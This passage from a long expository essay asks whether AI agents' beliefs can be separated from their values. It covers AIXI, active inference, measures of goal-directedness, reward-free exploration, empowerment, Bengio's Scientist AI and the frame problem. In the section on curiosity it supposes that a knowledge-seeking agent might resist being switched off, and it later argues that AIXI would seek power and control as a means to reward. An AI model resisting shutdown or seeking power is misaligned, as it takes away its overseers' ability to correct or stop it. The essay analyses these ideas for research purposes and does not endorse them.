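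The requirement also depends on what we count as an outcome. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so it is natural to treat "an umbrella in the rain" as a separate outcome. But then "six pieces of fruit while the valley is ripe" can be an outcome too, and the sceptical robot meets the requirement after all.

Giving the robots some influence over the world can help tell them apart. Suppose they can water the valley's trees first, and both believe that this raises the probability of World 1 by 0.05. The even-odds robot gains nothing, because its best choice is still to go to the hill for six pieces. For the sceptical robot, the value of going to the hill rises from 6 to (0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 4) = 6.4, so it would go to some trouble to water the trees. Some decision theorists hold that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has this kind of influence. But Baccelli argues that under some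 models other than expected utility, choices can reveal beliefs without it.

We can also use evidence other than choices. A person can tell us how likely they think rain is. If an engineer built the sceptical robot with one component for probabilities and another for values, anyone who opened it would find the 0.25. The duality limits what we can learn from behaviour, and it applies fully only if behaviour is our only evidence.

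### A belief that does the work of a goal

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, gives some prior probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter show that with a bad enough prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, AIXI can keep to an arbitrary routine as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

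Suppose the routine is to circle a rock, eating whatever falls nearby. The prior gives most of its weight to a disaster hypothesis, under which everything is normal while the robot keeps circling, but the first departure from the routine brings zero reward forever. In one version of the construction, this hypothesis has a probability of about 0.91, and the remaining 0.09 goes to an ordinary prior. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and circling is worth 0.3, the robot should stay, because leaving is worth at most 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. Both hypotheses predict the same experiences for a robot that circles, so it never collects evidence against the disaster hypothesis, and the odds stay at ten to one under Bayes' rule.

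The robot values only reward, and it circles the rock because it believes that doing so will bring reward. But anyone watching would say that its goal was to circle the rock, because it would ignore a pile of fruit ten metres away and would follow the routine in places it had never seen.

We could still find this out by changing the robot's circumstances. If circling gave almost no reward, the dogmatic robot would leave because it would have little to lose, whereas a robot that valued circling for its own sake would stay. Making the robot explore would also help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the problem is reduced by methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The dogmatic robot would eventually drive away from the rock, and a single reward would refute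 the disaster hypothesis. A robot that valued circling would learn the same fact and go back to circling.

Leike and Hutter also describe a prior with the opposite effect. It makes an agent with a limited lifetime believe that nothing it does will affect what happens, so every action looks equally good. This agent values reward as much as any other agent does, but its behaviour would show no sign of a goal. The construction is unnatural, as they acknowledge, since it needs a reference machine whose shortest program is longer than the agent's life. Both priors were invented to make a logical point, and neither shows that real learners often get stuck in this way.

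### Preferences written as predictions

In active inference, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, goals are a kind of prediction. According to the theory, the brain tries to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) gives the example of a hungry rat. On this account, the rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry, and pressing makes that prediction accurate.

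In the mathematics, the agent has a probability distribution C over the things it might observe, which the literature calls its prior preferences. Leaving out a term that rewards gathering information, it scores a plan by

score(plan) = Σ P(*o* | plan) × ln C(*o*)

Suppose C assigns a probability of 0.9 to "fed" and 0.1 to "unfed", whose logarithms are about −0.11 and −2.30. If going to the river leads to food 70% of the time, it scores (0.7 × −0.11) + (0.3 × −2.30), or about −0.76. Waiting leads to food 20% of the time and scores about −1.86, so the robot goes to the river. It would make the same choice, by the same margin of 1.10, with a utility of 2.2 for being fed and 0 for being unfed. We can translate any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into such a distribution and back, so writing preferences as probabilities doesn't remove them.

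The robot in this example has two probabilities for being fed. It predicts food with a probability of 0.2 if it waits, but its prior preferences give food a probability of 0.9. If the 0.9 were an ordinary expectation, a month of hunger ought to lower it. But as *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out, the prior preferences usually stay constant while the agent runs, even though researchers write them with the same letter P as its beliefs. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) calls the preference distribution, C, a "desired distribution" and traces several problems in the theory to how the theory builds this desire into the model.

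Some defenders of active inference accept that it still includes goals. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that the framework tries to do without reward by assuming that agents already have goals in the form of prior preferences. *Active Inference* (2026) treats beliefs as estimates of the world's hidden state and desires as preferences over observations, and counts keeping the two separate as an advantage.

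Yon and colleagues object to a bolder version, in which a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. Beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires lead an agent to change the world to fit them. If I reach for a mug by predicting that my hand is already there, I have to ignore my senses until the prediction comes true. Yet people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it, so they must represent both where the hand is and where they want it. Addiction is also hard to explain with one kind of state, since people can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

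*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) defends predictive processing by giving some predictions, called "first priors", priority over others. These play the role of desire. This may be a good account of how brains produce motivation, but it still relies on values, because a prediction that has priority over contrary evidence, and that the animal acts to fulfil, is effectively a value.

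### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

So far the robots have planned well. If we also allow for bad planning, far more combinations fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume that an observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and ask what the observer can conclude about its values. For a robot that usually finds its way to fruit, all these accounts fit perfectly:

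| What the robot values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Well, with a few biases |
| Nothing | It carries out a fixed set of responses whatever its values |
| Doing exactly what it does at each step | It always takes the most rewarding act |
| Avoiding fruit | It reverses its values and then plans like the robot in the top row |

Since a planner can ignore the reward function, any values are compatible with any behaviour. This is another no-free-lunch result, and the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this remedy fails here, because every account must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The "fixed responses" account is little more than that description, so it is always among the simplest. Describing the robot as wanting to avoid fruit takes only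 two more minus signs than describing it as liking fruit, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite.

They argue that an account of a person that we would find sensible has to be longer because it must include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, since nobody can write down the sensible account and measure its length. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, but both assume a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short.

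They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what agents tend to want or how well they plan, made without deriving them from behaviour. People must share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants. The researchers who separated knowledge from value in rats also relied on one when they assumed that illness made a food worth less to the rat. A rat that came to love the food but planned in a way that worked against getting it would also have pressed the lever less. Few people would take that explanation seriously, so the assumption is easy to accept for rats, but it is harder to justify for an unfamiliar kind of mind.

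In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a much more constrained kind of agent, which acts on a model of its world, and still find theoretical limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new surroundings. Goals and beliefs should be easier to tell apart in agents that can pursue many different goals on request, because a tester can change the goal without changing the beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that sufficiently flexible agents must have learned a model of their world, and gives a way to recover that model from their behaviour with limited error.

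### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how well we can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. To measure how strongly it pursues the cheese, we consider a range of imaginary mice, from one that always gets the cheese to one that never does. Each is as unpredictable as its success rate allows. We find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one and compare its predictions with random guessing:

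score = average ln(probability of the mouse's move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)

If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best imaginary mouse does too. The average logarithm is (0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. Scores range from 0 for a mouse that moves at random to 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese. As expected, the score fell towards zero when the researchers made an agent act more randomly in a small simulated world with a cliff and a goal.

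A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the imaginary mouse that never gets the cheese predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues say that adding a sign to the score would fix this, but that assumes the mouse isn't a perverse planner. They also prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate step, it must score at least as high for the step as for the target. So a high score for reaching the river can't show whether the river is a final goal or a way to get food. And every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. To avoid this, the researcher has to decide in advance which outcomes to consider.

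The measure also uses the world as it actually is, not as the agent believes it to be. Suppose a mouse loves cheese but is convinced that the cheese is always on the left. The mouse goes left every time and finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for wanting cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and its moves may fit all three. With two mice that respond to each other, the single-agent model fails and the alternatives quickly require too much computation. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could largely accept this, since they describe their score as a measure of evidence and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

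One response is to look for the agent's beliefs inside it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square. They trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, then checked the model's moves against this reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were the best moves in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

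Some of those matches must be luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity as if the agent or the goal had moved. Altering one layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect, and the model's moves changed only when they altered every layer at once. So the reconstructed map may not be the one the model uses to choose its moves.

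In another test by Arghal and colleagues, the maze contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could be a belief that the key would help or a preference for keys regardless of their use, and the model's moves are consistent with both.

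### How much of the sorting survives

These results are evidence against inferring built-in values from behaviour alone. An animal that approaches something from birth may value that thing, or may expect to get something else from it. Similarly, a system that only makes predictions may still have values, because a preference can take the form of a prediction.

They don't show that beliefs and values are the same thing. Going from "no choice separates them" to "nothing separates them" assumes that a belief or a value is nothing more than the choices it leads to. The robots can work differently inside even if they always act alike, and how they work inside determines what happens when someone copies their values or gives them new powers.

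A better way to classify a bias is to ask, as with the foraging robot, whether experience would correct it. The dogmatic robot treats circling like a goal, but its fear is an expectation, because it would disappear if the robot once left the rock and found food. The preference for being fed survives any amount of hunger, so it is a value, although the theory calls it a prior. To apply this test, experimenters need some control over what the system experiences and some assumption about how well it plans. They have both with rats and chicks. They can control a trained network's experience completely, but they know much less about how it plans, so the test is least reliable for trained networks, the systems whose goals people most want to know.

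## Can a system learn widely before it is given a goal?

If goals are so hard to read from behaviour, we could try building a system that learns about the world first and receives its goal afterwards. In expected utility terms, it would first improve its beliefs, P, and would then work with any values, U, we gave it.

### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a precise problem with two phases. In the first phase, an agent moves around an unfamiliar world and records where each action led, but receives no reward. In the second, it can no longer act. It is given a reward function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each place, and must use its records to find a plan whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The records must be good enough for any reward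 function, even one that an adversary designs to exploit their weak points.

Their algorithm makes every place a goal in turn. For each place and time step, the agent sets a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for everything else, and practises until it can get there about as reliably as possible. It then picks at random among the plans it has learned, follows them and records what happens. It uses these records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each place, and plans from those estimates for whatever reward it is given. So the agent does have goals while it explores, but they are temporary.

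The system can ignore places that it would almost never reach, whatever it did. Because no reward is larger than 1, those places could add very little to its total reward. The guarantee would fail if a goal gave a reward of a billion for a place the system had only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching.

The cost is the number of episodes, or separate trips of *H* steps, that the agent needs. Suppose the world has *S* places and the agent has *A* possible actions. If we leave out constants and logarithms, an agent that knows its reward from the start needs about

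*S* × *A* × *H*² / ε²

episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that, without a reward, every method needs at least about

*S*² × *A* × *H*² / ε²

The exploration their own method needs grows with *H*⁵ instead of *H*², but also with *S*². In a world of 1,000 places, preparing for any goal therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as much exploration as preparing for one known goal. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later methods that improved other parts of the formula but kept the *S*².

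An agent with one known goal needs to learn only how good each action is for that goal, but an agent that might receive any goal has to learn where each action leads. For each action in each place, it must estimate a probability for each of the *S* possible destinations.

The cost falls steeply if only a limited number of goals may come up. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that must learn *N* tasks from one period of exploration. It doesn't need to know what the tasks are, only how many to allow for. While exploring, it gives itself a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The number of episodes grows with *S* and with the logarithm of *N*:

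| What the agent must prepare for in a world of 1,000 places | Rough cost relative to one known goal |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 tasks | 14 |
| Any reward function | 1,000 |

These figures ignore constants and differences in how the methods depend on *H*. The two results are consistent. If each of the 1,000 places can be wanted or unwanted, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible goals, a number whose natural logarithm is about 693. Full neutrality requires a lot of exploration because the number of possible goals grows exponentially with the number of places.

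With a single task, the method of Zhang and colleagues needs about as many episodes as a similar algorithm that has access to the reward throughout. They infer that pursuing a reward doesn't necessarily speed up learning, and probably matters only if the reward collected along the way counts. But their comparison is about the worst case. In a valley where all the fruit grows by the river, a robot built to collect fruit could skip mapping the hills.

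*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that in linear Markov decision processes, an agent that explores before it is given a reward can learn with no more experience than one that knows the reward from the start. In these environments, a known list of features determines both where actions lead and what the rewards can be. The agent has to prepare only for rewards that those features can express, so whoever chooses the features also limits the possible goals.

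### One representation for many rewards

Successor features, which the AI researcher André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, use such a list directly. For each plan it knows, the agent learns how much of each feature the plan will produce in total, usually counting later events for less. The value of a plan is then

value(plan) = Σ *wᵢ* × ψ*ᵢ*(plan)

where ψ*ᵢ* is the expected total of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is the reward for one unit of it. Suppose the robot keeps track of fruit and soakings. Its river plan yields five pieces of fruit and three soakings, and its hill plan yields three pieces and none. If fruit is worth 1 and a soaking −1, the river scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the hill scores 3. If a soaking costs only 0.2, the river scores 4.4 and becomes the better choice. The robot can switch at once, without exploring again, because the ψ totals describe the world and only the weights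 express a goal.

However, the robot may never have learned the best plan for a new set of weights. And no choice of weights will make it count clouds, because clouds aren't among its features.

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, learn the features too. One network, B, describes each place by a short list of numbers. Another, F, takes the robot's position, its next action and its plan, and produces a second list. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products predicts how often the robot will visit that place. Given a reward function, the robot averages reward × B over many places, and the resulting list, *z*, specifies the plan to follow. If F and B were exact, this method would find the best plan for any reward function.

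In practice, the lists are too short for that. In a world of 10,000 places, a reward function can contain 10,000 independent numbers. If *z* has only 50, any two reward functions that produce the same *z* will lead to the same behaviour, however different they are. Training tends to preserve the distinctions that matter most for predicting the places in the training data. A robot that spent most of its time by the river will therefore represent goals about the river more accurately than goals about the hills.

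By 2025, such methods could control complicated simulated bodies. Researchers at Meta used a forward-backward representation to train a simulated humanoid that could copy movements, reach poses and pursue new rewards without further training. They also trained it to stay close to recordings of human motion, which better prepared it for goals that call for human-like movement. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent relative of successor features to teach simulated robots a range of skills without a reward. The method ties each skill to a direction of change in the learned representation. Replacing this restriction with a more flexible design made training much less stable and the behaviour worse. The restriction therefore helped the robots learn useful skills, although in theory a less restricted representation can serve more goals.

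### What a flexible agent has to know

An agent that can pursue many goals must have learned a great deal that isn't specific to any of them. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this precise for goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving each such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices alone, we can then estimate *P*, the probability that an action in one place leads to another, with an error of at most

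√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. If the agent can manage goals with 501 steps, this bound falls to about 0.03.

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together and observe which one it starts on. For example, we could ask the robot to attempt to cross a ford 50 times and either succeed more than *k* times or succeed at most *k* times. If it chooses the first goal for every *k* below 35 and the second from then on, it is acting as if each attempt has about a 0.7 probability of success. Because we know what the robot was asked to do, we can use its choices to infer what it knows.

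The researchers tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of each action. The researchers prove that such an agent can perform its task perfectly even if its choices contain no information about the probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's choices contain information about the probabilities, but not that the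 agent uses this information to plan.

An accurate model of this kind is neutral in the sense that we could use it to plan for any goal in that world. But the agent may not have learned about rare events, because they seldom affect whether it succeeds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a model needs to reproduce only the properties relevant to its intended purpose. A model built for some purposes may therefore leave out what another goal requires.

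### Curiosity and the noisy television

The real world has far too many states for an agent to practise reaching each one, so designers often give the agent a drive to explore, like the novelty reward that helped the bird find worms. We might expect such a drive to be neutral, since it isn't tied to food or any other particular outcome.

A common version rewards the agent for whatever it fails to predict. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a closely related problem. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the agent switches the machine on, it must permanently choose one of two modes. The inspection mode reveals whether the alarm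 will ever ring and then leaves the display blank. The play mode doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display running, showing a digit that the agent controls with a button and a colour chosen at random.

Each new colour is a fair coin flip, so it provides one bit of surprise. The agent already knows how the colours work and learns nothing from them, but it can keep collecting these bits for as long as it likes. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore always choose to play. Viteri and colleagues prove the same for an agent that prefers observations it has rarely seen, provided it has at least 64 steps.

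A better drive is information gain, which rewards changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. A coin flip with known odds provides no information gain. An agent that maximises information gain over a limited time inspects the alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability at the start, total information gain rewards every real improvement in exploration.

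Small changes in how we measure learning can make an agent prefer to learn less. Suppose the agent can either learn four unknown yes/no facts at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But if we reward the agent for the total amount by which its probabilities move, it gets 1.875 for learning all four at once and 3 for learning three separately, 1 for each fact.

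Even information gain can fail when there are infinitely many possible worlds. If the agent can watch the alarm forever, it eventually earns the same total of 2 bits in either mode, because a long silence makes it nearly certain that the alarm will never ring. The agent then has no reason to inspect, although an alarm could still be set for any later time.

Marcus Hutter and other theorists have studied knowledge-seeking agents, which are ideal agents with one of these drives as their only goal. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts the agents that seek surprise but not the ones that seek information. The two are the same in worlds without randomness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that knowledge-seeking agents learn their environment better than reward-seeking ones, because they never have to stop exploring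 to collect a reward.

A knowledge-seeking agent has a final goal, which is to learn, so it is not goal-neutral in that sense. If its route to an unexplored cave was blocked, it would find another, and it would want to get there even if the cave was no use for anything else. It might also resist being switched off, because it could then learn nothing more.

Maximizing information gain prepares a system fairly evenly for other goals, but it measures only how much information the system gains, regardless of its usefulness. The positions of all the grains of sand on a riverbank contain far more information than the positions of all the fruit trees. A robot with limited time would have to be told to prioritize the trees, or have some other way to judge relevance.

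### Keeping options open

Empowerment is another drive that doesn't name a particular outcome. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later:

empowerment = max I(actions; later outcome)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits we could learn about the actions from the outcome, and we take the maximum over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. In a world without chance, this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach eight places has an empowerment of 3 bits, one that can reach two has 1 bit, and one that can't move has 0.

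Researchers had long predicted that agents with this drive would gather resources, change their surroundings and try to survive, but had shown it only in simple settings. Ji and colleagues tested it in Crafter, a game in which a character collects materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Their agent first learns a set of skills, then estimates how many different things it could do from each situation and moves towards situations where it could do more. Without any reward from the game, it completed seven or eight of the 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of exploring without rewards. It made tools and learned to avoid or kill zombies. Early in one training run, it built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make complex things.

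Empowerment depends on which outcomes the designers decide to count as different. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When its own joints and position counted, it walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When only the ball's position counted, it walked to the ball and kicked it in different directions. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the items the character carried. They left out health and hunger because an agent that valued control over its health might learn to lower it.

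So the same drive produced quite different behaviour depending on what the designers chose to count. Counting everything isn't neutral either, because an agent can then gain empowerment from details that don't matter. With the alarm, an empowerment-seeking agent chooses to play because that lets it keep controlling the digit on the display.

### Does an ideal agent seek empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, maximises empowerment even though its only goal is reward. If they are right, a perfectly general intelligence would have a built-in desire for control, whatever reward we gave it.

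Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own choices instead of searching through every possible plan. They rearrange its equations to get, roughly,

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

The gap measures how much the agent's predictions of its own choices differ from the best plan. It shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so the paper concludes that the agent maximises empowerment.

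But the conclusion doesn't follow, because variational empowerment is only an estimate of true empowerment. If true empowerment is 3 bits and the estimate is 2 bits too low, the estimate is 1 bit. Closing that gap raises the estimate to 3 bits but gives the agent no more control. The argument doesn't show that the agent moves to places where its true empowerment is higher.

A simple case shows that it may do the opposite. Suppose a meadow offers eight destinations and no reward, while a cave with no way out gives a reward of 1 at every step. Once AIXI is confident of this, it will enter the cave and stay there, and its empowerment will fall from 3 bits to 0. It will also predict its own behaviour perfectly, so the gap will be zero.

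Hayashi and Takahashi also compare two regions with equal short-term rewards, one of which gives the agent more control. They say that an agent that seeks only reward might be indifferent between them, whereas one that also seeks empowerment would choose the one with more control. This comparison describes the effect of adding a desire for empowerment to an agent, and doesn't show that AIXI already has one.

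There is a better case that AIXI would seek power as a means. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it would arguably do so whatever kind of reward its creators used, since control usually helps an agent secure reward. AIXI also explores as a means to reward, so it needs no separate curiosity drive. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it balances exploration against reward implicitly, by maximising expected reward over its whole lifetime. *Value Under Ignorance* also proposes a version of AIXI that can maximise any continuous utility function, so the same ideal learning and planning could serve a very wide range of goals.

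### A predictor designed to have no goals

The Scientist AI is meant to avoid drives of this sort altogether. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero and elsewhere describe a July 2026 version in which the system first turns its source material into statements that are either true or false. It separates facts, such as measurements and proofs, from reports of what somebody said. For example, "the Earth orbits the Sun" is a fact, but a flat-earth website's claim about gravity goes in only as a record that the website made it. If a person writes about wanting to survive, the system should treat this as evidence about that person, not as language to imitate.

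A Predictor then learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given the data. For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. Finally, ordinary program code, called the scaffold, withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

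The system receives goals only through the scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that can receive a task, make a plan and propose an action, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The whole system may then be an agent even if the Predictor isn't one.

Bengio and Ghosn and their colleagues acknowledge that training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They prove, given certain assumptions, that

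probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy, before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that *R* is small because a serious, lasting harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. But it doesn't measure either number. It also specifies what the step that sorts facts from reports must achieve, but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. The theorem therefore shows what a builder would need to establish, but doesn't yet show that such a system can be both capable and free of goals.

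A scientist also has to decide what to investigate, which seems to require a goal. The Predictor doesn't make this decision during training, because it learns from a fixed set of data. It gains nothing by influencing what data people will collect later, since those data play no part in its current training. The scaffold or the people using it decide whether to run an experiment.

This answers the objection for the Predictor but not for the system as a whole. Somebody chose the original data for their own reasons. Further experiments may also involve choices that no neutral rule can settle, as another example from Viteri and colleagues shows. An agent wants to know two yes/no facts, but its first action reveals one of them and makes the other impossible to discover. If it asks about the first fact with probability *s*, its remaining errors about the two facts are (1 − *s*)/2 and *s*/2. Raising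 *s* improves the first answer and worsens the second, so to choose *s* we have to decide how much each fact matters. If the scaffold chose experiments by information gain instead, it would have a goal, though a fairly harmless one if its designers limited the means it could use.

Forecasts that make themselves true are a separate problem. Suppose the public will panic if the system says a bank is likely to fail. If the system publishes a probability of failure below 50%, the true probability is 5%, but if it publishes a higher one, the true probability is 90%. Either 5% or 90% would be accurate once published.

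The Predictor can estimate the event's probability for each forecast the system might publish. Bengio and colleagues call a forecast *q* consistent if

*q* = probability of the event, given that the system publishes *q*

The results of publishing never feed back into the same round of training, so that round doesn't reward the Predictor for steering events. When several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as picking the safer one. There may be no consistent forecast. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the system predicts a traffic jam and crowd onto it otherwise, every forecast could be wrong. The scaffold can then publish the one closest to being consistent.

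If the design works, the Predictor will have no preference about whether the bank fails. But forecasts of 5% and 90% would be equally accurate, and the choice of which to publish will affect what happens to the bank. The rule that picks the safer forecast is a value that the designers have written into the scaffold.

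## Does judging what is relevant already require values?

A system that receives a goal still has to work out which facts are relevant to it, however much the system has already learned. Some critics of neutrality think a neutral intelligence would fail at this task. No agent has time to check everything it knows, so it must ignore nearly all of it, and these critics think only an agent that already cares about something can tell what to ignore.

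### The frame problem

The difficulty first appeared in 1969 as a technical problem in logic. Suppose a program has rules that painting a box changes its colour and that moving a box changes its position. Someone paints the box blue and then carries it into the garden. The program can't infer that the box is still blue, because it has no rule that moving a box leaves its colour unchanged. Programmers could add a rule for every non-effect, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties they would need nearly 100,000 rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this version as more or less solved, since logicians now have workable ways to express that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

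Philosophers use the name for the wider problem of how a reasoner can ignore the countless facts that don't matter without first examining each one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. The teapot stays where it is, but a spoon resting in the cup would move with the cup. A robot that knew as much as a person couldn't recheck all its beliefs every time it turned a motor. It could check only the relevant ones, but relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an endless regress here, because a rule for recognising the situation would itself have to pick out relevant features.

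Planning adds to the problem because the number of possible sequences of acts multiplies with each step. If the fruit-eating robot can choose among 20 acts at each of 10 steps, it has about 10 trillion (20¹⁰) possible sequences. At a million sequences a second, checking them all would take about four months, and adding an eleventh step would raise that to more than six years. If something ruled out all but three acts at each step, 59,049 sequences would remain, and the robot could check them in less than a tenth of a second. The dispute is about what is needed to narrow the options this way.

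### Heylighen's argument

Heylighen thinks it has to be a system of values. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any realistic situation allows far too many sequences of acts for an agent to examine them all.
2. The agent therefore needs something that discards most of them in advance.
3. In organisms, evolved values do this.
4. General methods of search can't take the place of values, because they need a value system themselves.
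5. An intelligence that really separated knowledge from values, whether evolved or built, would therefore drown in possibilities.

He illustrates the first premise with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. These numbers are so large that faster computers would barely help in checking every possibility.

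These counts overstate the difficulty somewhat, because many sequences lead to the same situation. If the robot's world has only 1,000 distinct situations, a planner that works backwards from the last step has to compare about 1,000 × 20 × 10 = 200,000 choices instead of 10 trillion sequences. But the real world has far more than 1,000 situations, so the first two premises still hold.

The third premise comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who described "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by rejecting a bad act before it can kill the animal. Heylighen traces them back to the membrane of the first cells, which let food in and kept poisons out. Selectors that evolved more recently can reject a bad act sooner. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, but an animal that can see the bush and imagine the thorns can avoid it without being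 hurt. Evolution has added these mechanisms in layers, and Heylighen stresses that no overall score combines them.

But not all of these selectors are values. Heylighen includes echolocation, which a bat uses to locate insects, obstacles and open air. That information greatly narrows the bat's options, yet a robot built to map caves could use the same echoes without any interest in insects. He replies that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't show that most of the narrowing comes from valuation rather than information.

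The fourth premise has a similar weakness. Heylighen's example of a general method is hill-climbing, in which a searcher looks at the next few steps, takes whichever seems best and backs up if it reaches a dead end. The searcher must estimate how promising each step is, and he takes this to require a value system. But once there is a goal, the estimate is a prediction about what leads to it. When a chess program gives a position a 70% chance of winning, the only value involved is that winning is better than losing. Its owner could make it play to lose by reversing the reward and retraining it, without changing how it learns or searches.

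So the premises support a weaker conclusion than Heylighen's. A searcher needs a target and good beliefs about how to reach it, but only the target has to be a value.

### A general mind swamped by possibilities

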